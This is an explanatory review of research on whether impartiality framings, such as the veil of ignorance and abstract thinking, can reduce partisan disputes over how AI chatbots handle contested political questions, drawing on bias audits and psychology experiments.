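# Can Impartiality Framings Reduce Partisan Conflict over How AI Systems Behave?

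## What is the dispute over AI neutrality, and what is an impartiality framing?

An AI chatbot is politically neutral, in the simplest sense, if it does not favour some political viewpoints over others. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no system can fully meet this definition, in part because an answer that looks neutral from one ideological position looks biased from another. In the United States, the question has become partisan. According to *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post investigation by Schaul (2026), President Trump and other conservatives accuse chatbots such as ChatGPT of bias against them, while Democrats fear that Trump's 2025 executive order on neutral AI will tilt the same products to the right. The audience for these products is large, but its size is uncertain. *What does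 ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, reports that surveys put the share of US adults who have used AI for election information anywhere from 8 to 40 percent, depending on the wording.

People who argue over a rule usually know whom it will help. An impartiality framing presents the dispute as a question to settle without regard to which person, group or party gains from the answer. The hope is that people who would fight along party lines over a chatbot's answers could still agree on rules for how it should answer.

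### Four kinds of conflict over one answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the city should shift some police funding to social services. The chatbot replies with one paragraph for the idea and one of equal length against it. A Democrat who supports the shift and a Republican who opposes it both call the answer biased. The Democrat complains that it gives weak objections the same standing as good evidence, while the Republican complains that it makes a reckless proposal look respectable.

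The exchange is hypothetical, but it closely resembles a real experiment. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed 7,434 Americans AI answers on 20 contested issues, including police funding, and asked them to rate statements such as "This AI response is biased against my view." On police funding, people on the liberal side approved less of a two-sided answer than of one that argued only their side. The researchers put the drop at 14 percent and attribute it to disapproval of including the other side at all. They also cite the hostile media effect, a well-replicated finding that people with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

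Our Democrat and Republican could be in conflict in four ways, and a remedy for one may not affect the others. The first is partisan animosity, which is dislike and distrust of the other party and its supporters. Political scientists call its growth affective polarization. Disagreements over police budgets or chatbots can trigger this animosity, but it can also exist without them.

The parties' supporters may also want different policies. Issue disagreement is the distance between the two groups on a question such as police funding. People's positions follow party lines less closely than the word "partisan" suggests. Stray and colleagues asked participants for their positions on four issues, and most were neither liberal on all four nor conservative on all four.

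People may also disagree about which rule the chatbot should follow. One person may want equal space for each side, another may want the chatbot to say which side has the better evidence, and a third may want it to decline the question. A participant who read a two-sided answer on school vouchers objected that "There are not two sides of this coin," which was a complaint about presenting two sides at all, not about how well the model had balanced them.

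Finally, people who accept the same rule may disagree about whether an answer follows it. Another participant faulted an answer from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for calling the opposing view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend." The participant assumed that a chatbot should not disparage a side, and thought Claude had done so.

People can agree on a rule for how AI should behave and still disagree about whether a model follows it. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall describes a study in which he and two coauthors had Americans judge answers from leading models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave higher quality ratings to the answers that evaluators had scored as unslanted, yet Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in the same models. They differed mostly in degree. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When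 Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison 2025), a Stanford account of the research, reports that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven. However, a shared preference for unslanted answers is only weak evidence of a shared rule, because two people can both want "no slant" and mean different things by it.

Perceived slant, the political lean that readers see in an answer, can also change when the chatbot does not. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which Republicans who had received no message about bias were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. When the researchers told participants that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, that belief increased in both groups, and the difference between the parties shrank and was no longer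 statistically significant. So some of the dispute over whether a chatbot follows the rule comes from what people have heard about it.

Part of the dispute may also arise because the two complainants read different answers. In the Princeton audit, 160 ChatGPT users asked the same election questions from their own accounts, first with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and then with it off. With memory on, answers moved slightly toward the user's own party, though ChatGPT very rarely gave outright voting advice.

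### Four impartiality framings

The best-known impartiality framing is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose if they did not know which position they would hold under them. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, distinguish a thin veil, which hides facts about the chooser such as age, race, wealth and political convictions, from a thick one, which also hides basic facts about the society. Because people behind the veil cannot tailor a rule to their own advantage, even a selfish person has a reason to prefer one that is tolerable from every position.

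Rawls imagined idealised representatives choosing principles for the basic structure of a society. Later philosophers mostly use a looser version, in which we ourselves judge any moral question while ignoring a few personal facts. Experiments tend to be narrower still, and Paulo and Pölzler note that most of them hid only the participant's place in the income distribution. In a veil exercise for AI, people might choose how a chatbot should handle the police-funding question without knowing which side of it they would be on, or which party would be in government. Rawls described the veil as a device for "public- and self-clarification." Whether real partisans can set aside their party when asked is a separate empirical question.

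Under another framing, people consider an issue abstractly, in terms of its purposes and general principles, which psychologists call high-level construal. Instead of police funding, they consider whether an assistant that serves the whole public should argue for one side of a contested policy. The reasoning is that specific details remind people of their party loyalties and show who would benefit, while supporters of both parties share many general aims, such as safety and fair treatment.

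Rawls is again a source, through his idea of public reason. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) summarises this as the view that citizens of a democracy must justify their positions to each other with arguments and evidence that any citizen could reasonably accept. American law contains a similar principle in the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting speech because of the views it expresses. People can endorse that principle without having any particular speaker in mind. This makes abstract principles attractive, but it is also a reason to doubt them, because people who agree on the wording may have been picturing quite different speakers.

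Perspective-taking means imagining a situation as another person, here a political opponent, sees it. Its classic defence is John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that we should engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form." Mill was concerned with knowledge, and argued that people who have never met the best case against their opinion have poor grounds for holding it. Modern advocates also hope that people will find it harder to despise an opponent whose reasons make sense to them.

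The veil takes information away, whereas perspective-taking adds it. Stray quotes a professional mediator who similarly distinguishes being impartial, or favouring nobody, from being "multi-partial", or favouring everybody equally. The two attitudes could lead to different chatbots. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour nobody might accept its refusal to discuss police funding, but a refusal would not help someone who wants to hear the strongest case for each side.

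The simplest framing is just to call a rule neutral. When Trump signed the executive order, he promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality," according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). People accept a rule more readily if they believe its author is not trying to win, and calling it neutral is a quick way to tell them that. But the label requires no thought from listeners, who can still consider who is speaking and what else the rule contains. The think tank Brookings points out that the order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism among ideological biases, so a Democrat may well hear "impartiality" there as a party cue, meaning information about which party supports or benefits from a proposal.

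### What must hold for a framing to work

None of these arguments shows that a framing will reduce conflict in practice. For that, five things have to happen, here with a veil exercise on the police-funding question as the example:

1. The exercise changes how people judge a principle. More of them, say, come to favour equal space for both sides.
2. The change carries over to concrete cases, so that they judge an actual answer about police funding by that principle.
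3. It survives learning who gains. They hold to the principle after hearing that it will cost their own side a favourable answer, or that the other party's leaders support it.
4. It lasts beyond the session, ideally until the next public argument about a chatbot.
5. It occurs outside a study, among people whom no researcher has paid to sit down and do the exercise.

Losses at each step compound. If, for illustration, each of five steps held for 80 percent of the people who had passed the one before, about 33 percent (0.8^5) would reach the end. A framing can therefore do well at every step and still leave most people's positions unchanged.

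The steps also need different evidence. A single survey session can test whether people change their minds about a principle and apply it to an example. To test the third step, researchers have to tell participants who wins and who loses, then ask them again. Testing whether the effect lasts requires a follow-up survey, and the last step requires a record of what happened when a government, company or civic group tried the framing with the public.

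A lasting effect may be less necessary if a small body writes a binding rule for chatbots behind a veil of ignorance. The rule could stay in force after the body's members stopped thinking impartially, much as a constitution can. The third step would still be necessary, because the public would have to accept the rule once it knew who was losing by it.

### How researchers measure the effects

The usual measure of partisan animosity is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 points. Researchers report either the rating of the other party or the gap. The choice matters because the gap can also shrink when people rate their own party lower. The thermometer measures feelings about groups and does not measure whether people have changed their minds about police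 funding or what a chatbot should do.

Random assignment means that chance decides which treatment each participant receives. People normally choose their own chatbots, so comparing satisfied and dissatisfied users would mix up the effect of the answers with the kind of person who seeks them out. Stray and colleagues avoided this by showing each participant a randomly selected answer on each issue, without saying which model had produced it. With enough participants, the groups that read different answers are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their ratings is due to the answers.

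For yes-or-no outcomes, many studies report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 60 percent of people endorse a principle after a veil exercise and 40 percent do without it, the odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 and 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no effect. In this example, endorsement is only 1.5 times as common after the exercise, even though the odds ratio is 2.25.

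For outcomes on a scale, the standardised effect size, written *d*, allows comparison between studies that used different scales:

*d* = (average in the treated group − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If thermometer ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 points, a treatment that raises them by 4 points has a *d* of 0.2. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. With bell-shaped scores, a *d* of 0.2 puts about 58 percent of the treated group above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 percent if the treatment had no effect. Converting back to the original units helps where possible. In the Princeton audit, for example, a difference in slant of 0.12 standard deviations came to roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

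Preregistration means that researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. Studies of partisan conflict give researchers many places to look for an effect, since there are usually several outcomes and many subgroups, such as strong partisans or people who follow the news. When there is no effect, a test at the usual 5 percent threshold has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, and twenty independent tests have a 64 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). A filed plan lets readers check whether the published result is the one the researchers set out to test.

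## Does choosing rules behind a veil of ignorance bring partisans together?

Experiments on the veil of ignorance mostly hide a person's position in a game, a hospital or an income distribution, not their party. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about partisan conflict, though one set concerns rules for AI.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind asked people which principle an AI assistant should follow when its help benefits some people and not others. They recruited 2,508 UK residents online for five studies and analysed the responses of the 2,101 who answered the questions about the rules correctly.

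Each participant joined a group of four players, who were randomly assigned separate fields, some dense with trees and others sparse. Participants expected a cash bonus that grew with their harvest. They chose one of two principles for the assistant: collect trees for the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible by working in the dense fields. Participants were randomly assigned to choose either before or after learning which field was theirs. The other three players were bots, although in four of the studies the researchers said they were people.

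The table gives odds ratios comparing people behind the veil with people who knew their field. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the values compatible with the data.

| Version of the game | People analysed | Choosing to help the worst-off | Keeping one's choice when it would now cost something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 8.6 (2.3 to 34.0) |
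| Same, larger and preregistered | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 3.8 (1.9 to 7.7) |
| Real-time video game, preregistered | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 3.3 (1.1 to 10.5) |
| Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | no significant difference |
| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The two preregistered studies give the best estimate of the effect's size, because the odds ratio of 9.3 came from a small sample and has a very wide interval. If half the people who knew their field had chosen to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.2 would mean that about 69 percent did so behind the veil, a substantial shift for an exercise that takes a few minutes.

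The last column concerns the third step a framing must achieve, which is that its effect lasts after people learn who gains. After the harvest, the researchers moved each participant to a new, randomly chosen field and asked which principle they would want for another round. The relevant participants are those whose principle had helped them before but would not help them now, such as someone who had chosen to help the worst-off from a sparse field and then moved to a dense one. In the larger written study, 66 percent of these participants kept the principle if they had first chosen it behind the veil, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field.

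Part of this difference is probably built into the comparison. Some informed players in sparse fields probably voted to help the worst-off because they were the worst-off themselves, so they had less reason to support that principle after moving to a dense field. The veil also didn't make people more likely to stick with the rival principle of choosing the largest total. Among those who had chosen it and then moved to a sparse field, 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the informed group kept their choice. The extra round was also hypothetical, private and held minutes after the first, with no party leader telling players to switch.

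In the version with bare labels, participants still saw bar charts of who would get what, but "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions, and the veil no longer had a detectable effect on their choices (*P* = .21). Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle described in words before they reason about it morally. With 196 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, so it does not show that the veil has no effect without verbal descriptions. But if the descriptions do matter, a veil exercise on chatbot rules has a problem that the tree game did not have, because many people already associate the available words ("balance", "censorship", "misinformation") with one side or the other.

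### Political orientation and fairness in the tree game

Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants about their politics, and the results look encouraging. Behind the veil in the first study, a scale from liberal to conservative explained 2.5 percent of the variation in which principle people chose, and a left–right scale explained 1.0 percent. Attitudes to risk explained 6.5 percent, and whether people mentioned fairness when giving reasons for their choice explained 51.2 percent. These figures are Nagelkerke's *R*², which measures how well a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome and is only loosely a share of variance. The researchers conclude that the veil may be a way for people with different political beliefs to reach agreement.

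Those figures describe only the people behind the veil, so they cannot show whether the veil narrowed a political gap. Suppose that 70 percent of left-wing and 65 percent of right-wing participants behind the veil had chosen to help the worst-off. If the figures among people who knew their field were 55 and 50 percent, the veil would have raised both sides by 15 points and left the gap at 5. If those figures were instead 65 and 35 percent, the veil would have cut the gap from 30 points to 5. In both cases, political orientation would have the same weak link to choices made behind the veil.

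Partisans may not have disagreed much to begin with. Political parties have no policies on virtual trees, and because the fields were assigned at random, neither the left nor the right stood to gain more from either principle. A real test would use a rule that supporters of two parties already dispute and compare how far apart they are with and without the veil.

The large figure for fairness is also weaker evidence than it looks, because participants explained their choice only after making it and seeing the harvest, and the choice may have shaped the reason they gave. One wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." Fairness may have been that person's real motive. But someone who helped the worst-off out of caution, or from a guess about what the researchers hoped to see, would also find "fair" the obvious word for the choice. Someone who chose the largest total would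 have less reason to use it.

Two of the smaller studies give some grounds for this doubt. In the study with the bare labels, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than informed people did (odds ratio 2.4), but their choices did not differ significantly. In the study where participants knew that the other players were bots, the choices did differ, but the difference in how often people mentioned fairness fell just short of significance (*P* = .06). Both studies are too small to settle the question. Researchers could test whether thinking about fairness causes the choice only by prompting a random half of participants to think about it before choosing.

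### Lives, donations and ventilators

In earlier work, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested the veil on moral dilemmas in seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants. People in the veil group first said what they would want for themselves if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. They then judged the ordinary version of the same dilemma, as the comparison group did.

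In one of the dilemmas, a standard case in moral philosophy, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a footbridge into its path. Few people approve of pushing. Behind the veil, a participant imagines having an equal chance of being any of the six, so pushing gives them a five-in-six chance of survival and doing nothing gives them one in six. After working through those odds, people were more likely to approve of pushing in the ordinary version. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts toward the greater good in a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation.

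The donation decision is the closest of these to a test of group loyalty. Marketplace's *Want to be fair try ignorance* (2020) describes American participants choosing whether to give $200 to a charity that would cure two people in India of blindness or to one that would cure a single American. The veil group first imagined having a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians who would benefit and a one-in-three chance of being the American, and was then more likely to choose the Indian charity. The choice involved nationality rather than party, and the beneficiaries were not the participants' opponents, but the result suggests that the exercise can weaken a preference for one's own group as well as for oneself.

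The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other people's situations, either of which might change minds even without impartiality. To separate these effects, the researchers gave a comparison group similar arithmetic with unfair odds. In the self-driving car dilemma, the car can save nine pedestrians by sacrificing its passenger. The veil group imagined an equal chance of being any of the ten people, which meant a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian, while the comparison group imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. The veil group was more supportive of saving the nine. Equal odds therefore had an effect beyond that of arithmetic and ordinary perspective-taking.

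During a peak of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, the same team tested the procedure on a question hospitals feared they would soon face. In the scenario, a doctor has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old who needs it arrived first, and a 25-year-old who also needs it arrived moments later. Whichever patient gets the ventilator will live to 80. Participants judged whether it was acceptable for the doctor to give it to the younger patient. Those in the veil group first imagined that they had an equal chance of being either patient.

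In the first of two preregistered experiments, with 414 people in the main analysis, 66 percent of the veil group and 53 percent of the comparison group found it acceptable. In the second, with 1,256 people analysed, the figures were 61 percent and 53 percent. More people in the veil group were excluded for failing the comprehension questions, which could have distorted the comparison, but the effect remained when the researchers included everyone.

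In the second experiment, the veil made the most difference among older participants. Only 33 percent of those aged 60 or over in the comparison group accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 62 percent in the veil group. Behind the veil, the age groups no longer differed significantly in their moral judgments. The oldest group had only 110 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, unlike the tree game, this experiment measures the gap between two groups with opposed interests both with and without the exercise. Replacing age with party, and ventilators with a disputed rule for chatbots, would test the AI question directly.

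Even here, age groups differed behind the veil. During the exercise, when everyone imagined even odds of being young or old, 83 percent of the youngest group wanted the ventilator to go to the 25-year-old, compared with 62 percent of the oldest. Perhaps the years after 65 look more valuable to people who are living them. Equal odds remove the advantage of being young or old in the story, but people keep their own opinions about what makes a life go well.

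### Less selfish is not the same as closer together

Impartial people favoured different principles in different experiments. In the tree game they gave up some of the total to help the worst-off, while in the moral dilemmas they mostly chose the greatest good overall. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take their results as support for consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on its outcomes. Rawls expected people behind the veil to protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise the overall return.

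The set-up explains some of the difference. In the footbridge case each person has one life at stake, so the option that saves the most people also gives everyone behind the veil the best odds. In the tree game players start out unequal, and the largest total comes from helping those who already have most. Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, tested versions of the veil based on Rawls and on Harsanyi with dilemmas about self-driving cars, and found that its effect also seemed to depend on the order in which participants learned the facts. Anyone who organised a veil exercise on chatbot rules would have to pick the options and the order, and a suspicious partisan could reasonably ask who had picked them.

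*Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us*, a more recent working paper (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2024; revised November 2025), supports the narrower claim that the veil reduces selfishness. Participants decided whether to sell a "lemon", a defective good, to a willing buyer. Some decided before learning whether they would be the seller or the buyer, while others knew they were the seller. Not knowing their role made people behave less selfishly, whether the instructions used market language or neutral terms.

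Partisans may disagree strongly without being selfish, however, and an experiment in Bonn suggests that removing selfishness can make people disagree more. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, paired 640 participants, mostly students, as deciders and recipients. Each decider made 36 choices between two ways of dividing money. One option always paid the decider 10 tokens (10 euro cents) more, and the decider could give up those tokens to raise or lower the recipient's income. Some participants first stated which option they found morally right in each case, before learning their roles. The rest went straight to the paid choices.

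Among participants who knew nothing about other people's choices, stating a moral view behind the veil made people much less selfish, raising the average sacrifice from 37 tokens to 71. But it also increased the spread of their choices from 33 tokens to 44, measured in cases where more equality meant a smaller total. When Kurschilgen told other participants how earlier deciders had behaved, the exercise still increased the spread, from 28 tokens to 37.

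The deciders disagreed deeply in their stated opinions. Of those who gave one, 47 percent leaned toward efficiency, meaning the largest combined payoff, 18 percent toward helping the poorer person, and 18 percent toward equality, while 14 percent thought it right to take the money. At one extreme, people thought a decider should accept 100 tokens instead of 110 so that a recipient who already had more could get 204 instead of 120. At the other, people thought a decider should accept 80 instead of 90 to cut the recipient's payoff from 180 to 96.

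Kurschilgen explains the result with a simple model. Each person's choice is a weighted average of three things: the option that pays best, the option that others usually take and the option that the person thinks right. If the weights are *c*, *n* and *m*, and two people differ only in their moral ideals *x* and *y*, then

distance between their choices = *m* / (*c* + *n* + *m*) × |*x* − *y*|

Suppose two people's ideals are 10 units apart, money has a weight of 3, morality has a weight of 1, and neither person cares what others do. They then choose options only 2.5 units apart, because their shared interest in money brings their choices closer. If reflection raises the weight of morality to 3, money matters relatively less and the distance doubles to 5, although neither person has changed their ideal.

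The design cannot isolate the veil's effect, because the comparison group neither stated a moral view nor made any judgment before learning its role. Asking people what is right might polarize them even without a veil. Kurschilgen also did not study party. The increase in spread came largely with a widening gap between men, who moved toward efficiency, and women, who moved toward equality. But there is no obvious reason why political ideals should behave differently. If they behave the same way, partisans who stop asking what helps their side could end up arguing harder about what is right.

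### What two impartial people can still dispute

A small version of the harvest game separates the two sources of conflict. Four people hold 4, 8, 12 and 20 units. An assistant can add either 4 units to the poorest person's harvest or 8 to the richest person's.

| | Poorest | Second | Third | Richest | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 11 | 4 |
| Add 4 to the poorest | 8 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
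| Add 8 to the richest | 4 | 8 | 12 | 28 | 13 | 4 |

If all four people know their places, the poorest and the richest each want the assistant for themselves, so their interests conflict. The two in the middle get the same harvest either way. Behind a veil, where each person has an equal chance of being in any of the four places, nobody can choose a rule to favor themselves, and the conflict between the richest and the poorest disappears.

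Ana and Ben, two of the four, may still disagree. Ana thinks a group should look after whoever has least, so she compares the minimums and chooses 8 over 4. Ben thinks a group should produce as much as it can, so he compares the averages and chooses 13 over 12. Neither is favouring anyone. Their conflict is over values, so telling them again to be impartial would not help.

The veil would settle their argument if one option were better by both standards. If the assistant could add 9 units to the poorest person, the average would be 13.25 and the minimum 8, and both Ana and Ben would choose that. So a veil can produce agreement among people with different values when only self-interest kept them from choosing an option they all rate highly, but not when their standards rank the options differently.

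Disputes over chatbots can involve both partisan interests and principles. A party that expects to control the agency enforcing a neutrality rule has an interest in a vague rule, while the party out of power wants a strict one. If they had to write the rule before knowing who would govern, both would have reason to want protection against abuse, just as people choosing election rules before they know who will win have reason to want fair ones. But the two users who disagreed about whether a chatbot should give equal space to both sides on police funding or say which side has the better evidence may have reasons that don't depend on which party benefits. One may think that a machine should leave political judgment to citizens, while the other thinks that it should never present weak claims as equal to strong ones.

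People rarely know how much of their position comes from their interests and how much from their values. One way to find out is to change which side the rule benefits. If someone wants a chatbot to declare a winner on police funding but objects when it declares the other side the winner on another issue, they were probably defending an interest. If they still support the rule, the disagreement is more likely to be about values.

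### Rawls's veil also hides convictions

Rawls's own veil was also meant to hide people's values. Fritz and Cox (2019), in *Conflicting demands on a modern healthcare service*, note that it conceals religious and political convictions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, describes it as hiding people's "own particular moral beliefs" and proposes using it to choose principles for AI. Behind that veil, Ana would not know that she cares most about the worst-off, nor Ben that he cares most about the total, so neither could argue from their own ideal.

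The experiments do not hide participants' political convictions from them. Weidinger and colleagues could withhold the location of a participant's field because they assigned it, but they could not withhold the participant's opinion about inequality. Researchers can ask a committed Republican to imagine not knowing their own politics. Some people may manage it, but others will rely on the convictions they were asked to forget and report the result as impartial. Rawls avoided this problem because his choosers were imaginary, so he could stipulate what they did not know.

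Gabriel suggests that people behind a full veil would choose different principles for different kinds of AI, though they might agree on some, such as preserving opportunities for human control. This is a philosopher's argument, not a conclusion reached by a panel of Democrats and Republicans. Even people who agree that humans should stay in control can want opposite answers from a chatbot on police funding.

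Paulo and Pölzler argue that veil experiments support a moral judgment only if the veil is effective and robust. Pölzler now leads IMPARTIAL, an EU-funded project at the University of Graz that aims to test both properties. According to CORDIS's *Investigating the 'veil of ignorance' to increase impartiality*, the researchers plan to examine how much irrelevant factors sway people's judgments behind the veil, and whether the exercise does what philosophers want it to do. The published descriptions report no findings. University of Graz's *Making Morality Impartial* gives the project's end date as October 2026, while the project's home page gives September 2028.

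The project's stated premise is that partiality partly explains the growing moral disagreement on issues such as abortion and climate change. This is plausible for disputes over who should pay to cut emissions, where people's answers tend to suit their own country. It is less plausible for abortion, where many people on both sides have nothing personal to gain. The dispute over neutral AI lies somewhere between these cases, and a veil of ignorance is likely to help only with the part that comes from people wanting their own side to win.

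## Does abstract thinking narrow political disagreement?

Abstract thinking, which focuses attention on a rule's purpose, might help with the disputes over values that a veil of ignorance does not address. That depends on whether the two sides' deeper values are more alike than their positions.

### Construal level theory

The idea comes from construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to develop in the 1990s. A construal is a mental picture of something. According to the theory, people form more abstract pictures of things that feel distant in time, space or likelihood, or socially distant, as when the person involved is unlike them. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love a year ahead, but about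 what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony the day before.

The argument that distance narrows political disagreement starts from the claim that distance makes people think more abstractly, and it needs two more steps. First, people should rely more on values and moral rules when they think abstractly, because values and moral rules are general. *Morality and psychological distance*, a book chapter on the theory, proposes this for distant events. Second, if supporters of both parties hold the same values, relying on them should bring their judgments closer.

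Most experiments on politics try to induce abstract thought directly rather than by varying psychological distance. In one common exercise, participants write why they would want to stay healthy, then why that answer matters, and so on for four rounds. Someone might go from "to have more energy" to "to be there for my children." The comparison group answers "how" questions, and might go from "exercise more" to "buy running shoes." In another exercise, participants see a word such as "dog" and name either a category it belongs to ("pet") or an example of it ("poodle"). Some researchers print the political material in faint type, because earlier work suggested that people think more abstractly about text that is hard to read.

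### The mosque and tolerance experiments

In 2010 Americans argued over a plan to build a Muslim community centre and prayer space near the site of the September 11 attacks in New York. Liberals mostly supported the plan, which became known as the "Ground Zero Mosque," and conservatives mostly opposed it. Psychologists had 174 students at a Midwestern university answer either "why" or "how" questions about health. The students then looked at pictures of the attacks, read about the plan and rated it. The researchers excluded 37 students who had placed themselves exactly in the political centre, leaving 89 liberals and 48 conservatives.

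On the researchers' scale, 0 was neutral and one unit was roughly a standard deviation. After the "how" questions, liberals averaged 0.40 and conservatives −0.70, a gap of 1.10. After the "why" questions, the averages were −0.01 and −0.14, a gap of 0.13, which was no longer statistically significant. In an online experiment, 128 liberals and conservatives read three arguments for the project and three against it, in either clear or faint type. The gap was 1.35 with clear type and 0.70 with faint type.

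The first result may exaggerate how much "why" questions reduce disagreement, because they were compared only with "how" questions, which may have pushed people apart. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 71 liberal and conservative students rated the project on the same scale without doing either exercise. The gap between them was 0.61, a rough estimate of the ordinary gap and about halfway between the other two figures. If the groups of students were comparable, the "how" questions widened the gap about as much as the "why" questions narrowed it, so the benefit over ordinary thinking was only about half the difference between the "why" and "how" groups. The faint-type experiment has a natural baseline, since most text is easy to read. But people may read faint text less closely, which could weaken everyone's reactions without making anyone think more abstractly.

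Luguri, Napier and Dovidio (2012) studied feelings toward groups rather than views on a policy in *Reconstruing Intolerance*. They started from the economist Gunnar Myrdal's observation that Americans in the 1940s believed in equality as a national ideal while holding everyday prejudices against particular people. If thinking abstractly brings the ideal to mind, it should reduce prejudice most among people whose feelings conflict with that ideal. They used feeling thermometers to measure warmth toward gay men, lesbians, Muslims and atheists.

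In the first experiment, 64 people answered the "why" or "how" questions about health. Conservatives rated these groups almost 15 points higher after the "why" questions than after the "how" questions, while liberals' ratings did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, 168 people did the word exercise. Conservatives who named categories rated the groups about 10 points higher than those who named examples, and liberals' ratings were the same in both conditions. Conservatives who named categories also agreed more with statements about the importance of fairness, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference in conservatives' ratings.

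In the second, larger experiment, political orientation still had a reliable effect among abstract thinkers, although the paper's summary reports that it had none. For each step toward the conservative end of a six-point scale, ratings were 5.8 points lower among people who had named categories and 9.3 points lower among those who had named examples. The difference between those two slopes fell just short of significance (*P* = .07).

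The two sets of experiments are also hard to explain in the same way. In the mosque study, both sides moved toward indifference. If abstract thinking had brought a shared value such as religious freedom to mind, liberals should not have become less supportive of the project. The mosque researchers think abstract thinking makes people more critical of their first reactions. In the tolerance study, only conservatives moved, as one would expect if the exercise reminded people of a value that liberals were already applying. In a dispute over a chatbot, the mosque researchers' explanation implies that both complainants would become less sure of themselves, whereas the explanation based on fairness implies that only someone whose complaint conflicts with their own idea of fairness would change their mind.

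Luguri and colleagues did not expect abstract thinking to reduce all hostility. It did not change feelings about Black or Latino people, and the researchers warned that it could worsen a conflict by drawing attention to the beliefs behind it, such as when each side considers a piece of land holy. In later work on the same theory, abstract thinking brought liberals and conservatives closer on policy when they were thinking about their national identity. None of these results concerns partisan animosity, because participants rated a building project, policies or minority groups, not the opposing party.

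### When abstract thinking drives people apart

*Re-construing politics* (2016) reports two experiments in which abstract thinking polarized attitudes on social inequality. Abstract thinking also made people more traditional, including more opposed to homosexuality. That result is hard to reconcile with the tolerance study, in which conservatives who thought abstractly felt warmer toward gay men and lesbians.

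A variant of Kurschilgen's weighted-average model shows how abstract thinking could have opposite effects on different issues. In this version, a person's judgment combines a first reaction with a principle, which has weight *w*. If two people use the same weight, then

gap in judgments = (1 − *w*) × gap in first reactions + *w* × gap in principles

Suppose their first reactions are 10 points apart and abstract thinking raises *w* from 0.2 to 0.6. If their principles are 2 points apart, the gap in their judgments falls from 8.4 points to 5.2. If their principles are 14 points apart, it rises from 10.8 to 12.4. Liberals and conservatives may share a general belief in fair treatment but disagree deeply about how much inequality is acceptable, so abstract thinking could narrow their disagreement on the first question and widen it on the second.

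Abstract thinking may or may not narrow the dispute over chatbots. "Why" questions may only lead people back to principles they already disagree about, such as whether a chatbot should leave political judgment to citizens or tell them which side has the better evidence.

Abstract thinking could also increase political disagreement. *An Abstract Mind is a Principled One* (2018) proposes that thinking abstractly makes a person's answers to political questions more consistent. If people with mixed positions, like most participants in Stray and colleagues' AI study, became consistent liberals or conservatives, they would agree with the other side on fewer issues.

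Thinking about an issue more personally can sometimes narrow a gap too. Conservatives tend to judge "disrespecting an elder" more harshly than liberals do. In an experiment in *Making it personal* (Dyer and Williams, 2024), liberals judged it as harshly as conservatives after considering how it could affect them, for example if someone were mean to their own grandmother. The researchers expected the same effect on conservatives' judgments of a company that lied about its pollution, but both sides already objected to the lie about equally.

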